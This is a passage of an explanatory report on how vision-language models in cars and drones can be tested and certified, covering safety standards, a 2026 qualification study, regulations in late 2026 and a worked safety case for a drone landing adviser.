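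Engineers can stage encounters cheaply in simulation, but the results are useful only if the model behaves in the simulator as it would on the road. They can check this by running some of the same encounters in both. For a VLM, the simulated images must be realistic, as well as the movements of the traffic. In the benchmark that linked drone pictures to street views, models' scores differed by an average of 2.6 percentage points between simulated and real scenes. That difference is small enough for comparing models, but far too large for demonstrating a failure rate of 0.1%.

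Finally, a company can release a system in stages, first with a few vehicles at low speed under supervision, then more widely if the results are good. This assumes that the early stages resemble the later ones, that someone notices and reports the errors, and that the company can stop the fleet quickly. The public also bears some of the risk while the company gathers evidence.

### What the safety standards require of perception

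ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, deals with faults such as a broken wire or a software bug. A VLM that misses a pedestrian in low sun may have no such fault, because every component is working as designed.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system that is working normally, or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers identify the conditions that trigger a dangerous error, such as sun glare, and estimate the risk. They then reduce it by improving the system, adding a sensor or restricting where the car may operate. They must also look for dangerous situations that nobody has listed yet, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't set a universal maximum miss rate for pedestrian detectors.

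ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this thinking to AI in road vehicles. Developers translate the car's safety goals into requirements for the AI component, such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians at dusk. They also have to show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and monitor the component after release. Showing that the training data are suitable is difficult for a carmaker that buys a general-purpose VLM, since it usually can't inspect them.

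UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For perception, the developer has to argue that the system's categories cover what it will meet in its operating conditions, and that it copes with objects outside those categories. Developers choose their own tests and pass marks but have to defend them to an independent assessor.

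### A proposal for qualifying VLMs

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, September 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give little concrete guidance on how to test a VLM. It proposes a procedure for screening models before anyone builds them into a car.

The engineers first fix a short list of objects that matter for safety: cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians and traffic lights. People label a set of pictures by written rules, and the VLM gets the same rules in its prompt. It must answer with a plain list, such as "car, car, traffic light red". A program matches synonyms and compares the two lists, so no language model has to judge the answers. The error rate for a picture is:

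(objects invented + objects overlooked) / all objects in either list

For example, if a picture shows two cars, a pedestrian and a red light, and the model lists a car, a red light and a bus, it has invented the bus and missed one car and the pedestrian. The picture and the list together contain five different objects, so the error rate is 3 / 5 = 60%.

The trial used 1,000 daytime pictures from nuScenes, all taken in Boston by the front camera.

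| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a perfect list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Objects invented | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Objects overlooked | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

All three models missed far more objects than they falsely reported, and Mahawatta Dona and colleagues point out that missing a road user is the more dangerous error. GPT-4.5-preview, the best of the three, missed about 1.6 objects per image. These are old models, so newer ones may do much better.

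The study also tested a check that could run in a moving car, where nobody knows the right answer. LLaVA described each picture five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four descriptions supported the first. The check accepted only 62 of the 1,000 descriptions. The study counted 57 of those as correct, but the check also rejected 633 others that the study counted as correct. That makes 690 correct descriptions, which is hard to reconcile with LLaVA's 78 perfect lists, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Each response took about six seconds on average, which is too long for controlling a car.

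The procedure takes few resources and is repeatable, so it is a reasonable way to reject weak models. It isn't enough to approve one, because it sets no pass mark and doesn't test distance, position or movement. It also requires models to leave out pedestrians on the pavement, so a model that reported a child standing at the kerb would be marked wrong, even though that report could be useful.

### The law in late 2026

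China has a mandatory standard for self-driving vehicles, GB 44721-2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* gives its publication date as 30 July 2026 and its start date as 1 July 2027. The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles, but not to automatic parking. It covers Level 4 and Level 3, in which the car drives itself in some conditions but the driver must take over when asked. According to TechNode, the final text also covers remote assistance, which failed when a Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin. A March summary, IGARR's *China* (2026), lists an assessment of the maker's safety case and physical conformity tests among the standard's methods.

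The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026. One, Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the EU's members. The other is a template that countries in a wider group, including the United States and China, can choose whether to adopt. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the binding regulation was still a draft in early December. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

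Both UN texts require an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The maker must support this claim with a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring after release. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the rules rely on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets each maker explain how it applies the comparison with a careful driver. This flexibility suits a new technology, but two makers could justify similar cars by quite different standards.

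None of these rules covers systems like XPENG's, which a driver must supervise. A separate mandatory standard for them takes effect in China on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The UN's rule on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, leaves the driver responsible at all times. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, and NHTSA is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027.

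US rules still require most commercial drone operators to keep the aircraft in sight. To fly further, an operator needs an individual waiver under a set of rules called Part 107, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Part 108, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025, would create a routine approval process. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. The FAA continues to approve flights case by case. dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) describes one such flight from Louisiana to an offshore platform, which included a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery.

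In the EU, drone flights beyond the pilot's sight normally fall into the "specific" category of Implementing Regulation 2019/947. The operator assesses the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the national authority decides whether to authorise the flight. The American and European rules both deal with the danger of the flight itself, so a surveillance operator could comply with them fully and still send police to the wrong house because a VLM misread an image.

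### Text answers and model updates

These rules fit a VLM badly in some respects, starting with its output. A conventional detector produces a box and a label, which a tester can compare with the right answer. A VLM might write, "The field looks mostly clear, though there may be someone near the hedge." The tester and the software that acts on the answer both have to classify it as a warning or not. The same model may word its answer differently the next time, or reach a different conclusion. Using a second language model to grade the answers adds that model's errors.

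Restricting the VLM to a few fixed answers, as Mahawatta Dona and colleagues did, solves much of this. The VLM loses some of the flexibility that made it attractive, but engineers can test its output.

A VLM that drives the car directly is harder to fit into the rules. Japan raised this problem at the UN working group in October 2026, in a paper on cars that use a single AI model for the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan is concerned that the model's decisions are hard to inspect, that engineers may be unable to reproduce them, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group discuss whether such systems need their own requirements.

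UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to track software versions and assess whether an update affects an approved system. With ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects. This is harder with a VLM, because further training can alter billions of parameters at once, and improving one skill may weaken another. When researchers trained Gemma to decline questions it lacked the evidence to answer, it got worse at locating objects on the map.

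The error bounds from a test apply only to the model version tested. Demonstrating an error rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 independent cases with no mistakes, and a company that updates its model monthly would need to repeat the test every month. It would also need a supply of new cases, because its engineers would gradually tune the model to any set they kept reusing.

A carmaker or drone operator that uses a frontier model over the internet has even less control, because the supplier can change or withdraw it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5-preview from its API in July 2025, more than a year before the qualification study appeared.

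### A safety case for a drone's landing adviser

Suppose a drone inspects pipelines in open country, out of its pilot's sight. If its battery runs low, the drone may have to land away from its base. A depth sensor finds flat patches of ground, and a VLM labels a picture of each one "clear", "not clear" or "unsure". The remote pilot sees only the sites labelled "clear" and approves one. During the descent, a thermal camera and a downward-facing lidar stop the drone if they detect a person or an obstacle. The VLM can remove a site from the list, but it can't add one or authorise a landing. The figures below are invented to show how the argument works.

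The claim is that at most one landing in 10,000 is on an unsafe site. A site is unsafe if a person is within 10 metres, or if a vehicle, cable, water or steep slope is within 5 metres.

The operating conditions are daylight, dry weather, open country, and pictures taken from 20 to 40 metres up. The exact model, prompt and image size are also part of the conditions. The drone must keep enough battery to hover for a minute while the VLM and the pilot decide, and then to reach a landing place that the operator surveyed before the flight. It flies there if no site is clear within that minute.

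The claim depends on four things, each of which needs its own test.

| What has to be true | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of the sites offered to the VLM are unsafe | 1,000 sites from ordinary flights | No more than 80 unsafe |
| The VLM clears at most 1% of unsafe sites | 300 unsafe sites | None cleared |
| The VLM clears at least 80% of safe sites | 300 safe sites | At least 255 cleared |
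| The pilot and sensors miss at most 5% of the unsafe sites that the VLM clears | 60 such sites, with dummies as people | None missed |

In the worst case that these results allow, unsafe sites would make up this share of the sites the VLM clears:

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14%

If the pilot and sensors miss 5% of those, about one landing in 14,000 will be on an unsafe site, which meets the target. The test on safe sites is necessary because a model that rejected everything would pass the test on unsafe ones. Rejecting many safe sites would also raise the share of unsafe ones among those it clears.

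The 300 unsafe sites have to be different places, not repeated pictures of a few fields. Some should be safe sites to which the testers have added a dummy or a vehicle, so that the model can't pass just by recognising the kind of place. Even then, a model could score well overall but be poor at detecting a particular hazard. If only 20 of the sites have cables, a model that gets all 20 right could still miss about 14% of cables. The operator could test many more sites with cables, or use a map to keep the drone away from power lines.

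Each of the four bounds in the table has 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. Each test would have to be stricter to give 95% confidence in all four together, and the number of unsafe sites needed would rise from 300 to about 440.

The last test is the hardest to carry out and probably the weakest part of the case. It has to use sites that the VLM wrongly cleared, because a condition that misleads the VLM may also mislead the pilot and the sensors. A good VLM makes few such mistakes, so engineers would have to search through difficult pictures to find 60 of them, and these may differ from the mistakes it makes in service.

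After these tests, the VLM should run on real flights while pilots choose landing sites without seeing its answers. Fully automatic landing has so far fallen well short of what this case requires. In the simulated city described earlier, GPT-5 landed safely in 15 of 20 trials, with no pilot to check its choices.

Some findings would invalidate the case for relying on the VLM even after approval. At the highest rate the claim allows, the VLM would clear an unsafe site an average of about 0.7 times in 500 landings. If it cleared three in the first 500, the operator should stop using its advice and investigate, because that would have only about a 3% chance of happening if the assumptions were right.

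The operator should also check whether pilots examine the pictures, by adding known bad sites to their training sessions. If pilots approve whatever the VLM clears, the case has lost one of its safeguards. A single cause could also defeat several safeguards at once. Glare would spoil the picture for both the VLM and the pilot, and on a hot day the ground may be as warm as a person. Only the lidar would then be left to detect someone lying in the grass.

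Flying the drone at night or over a crowded park would take it outside the tested conditions. Changing the model, the prompt or the image compression would also invalidate the evidence, and the drone would have to fly without the VLM's advice until engineers repeated the tests.
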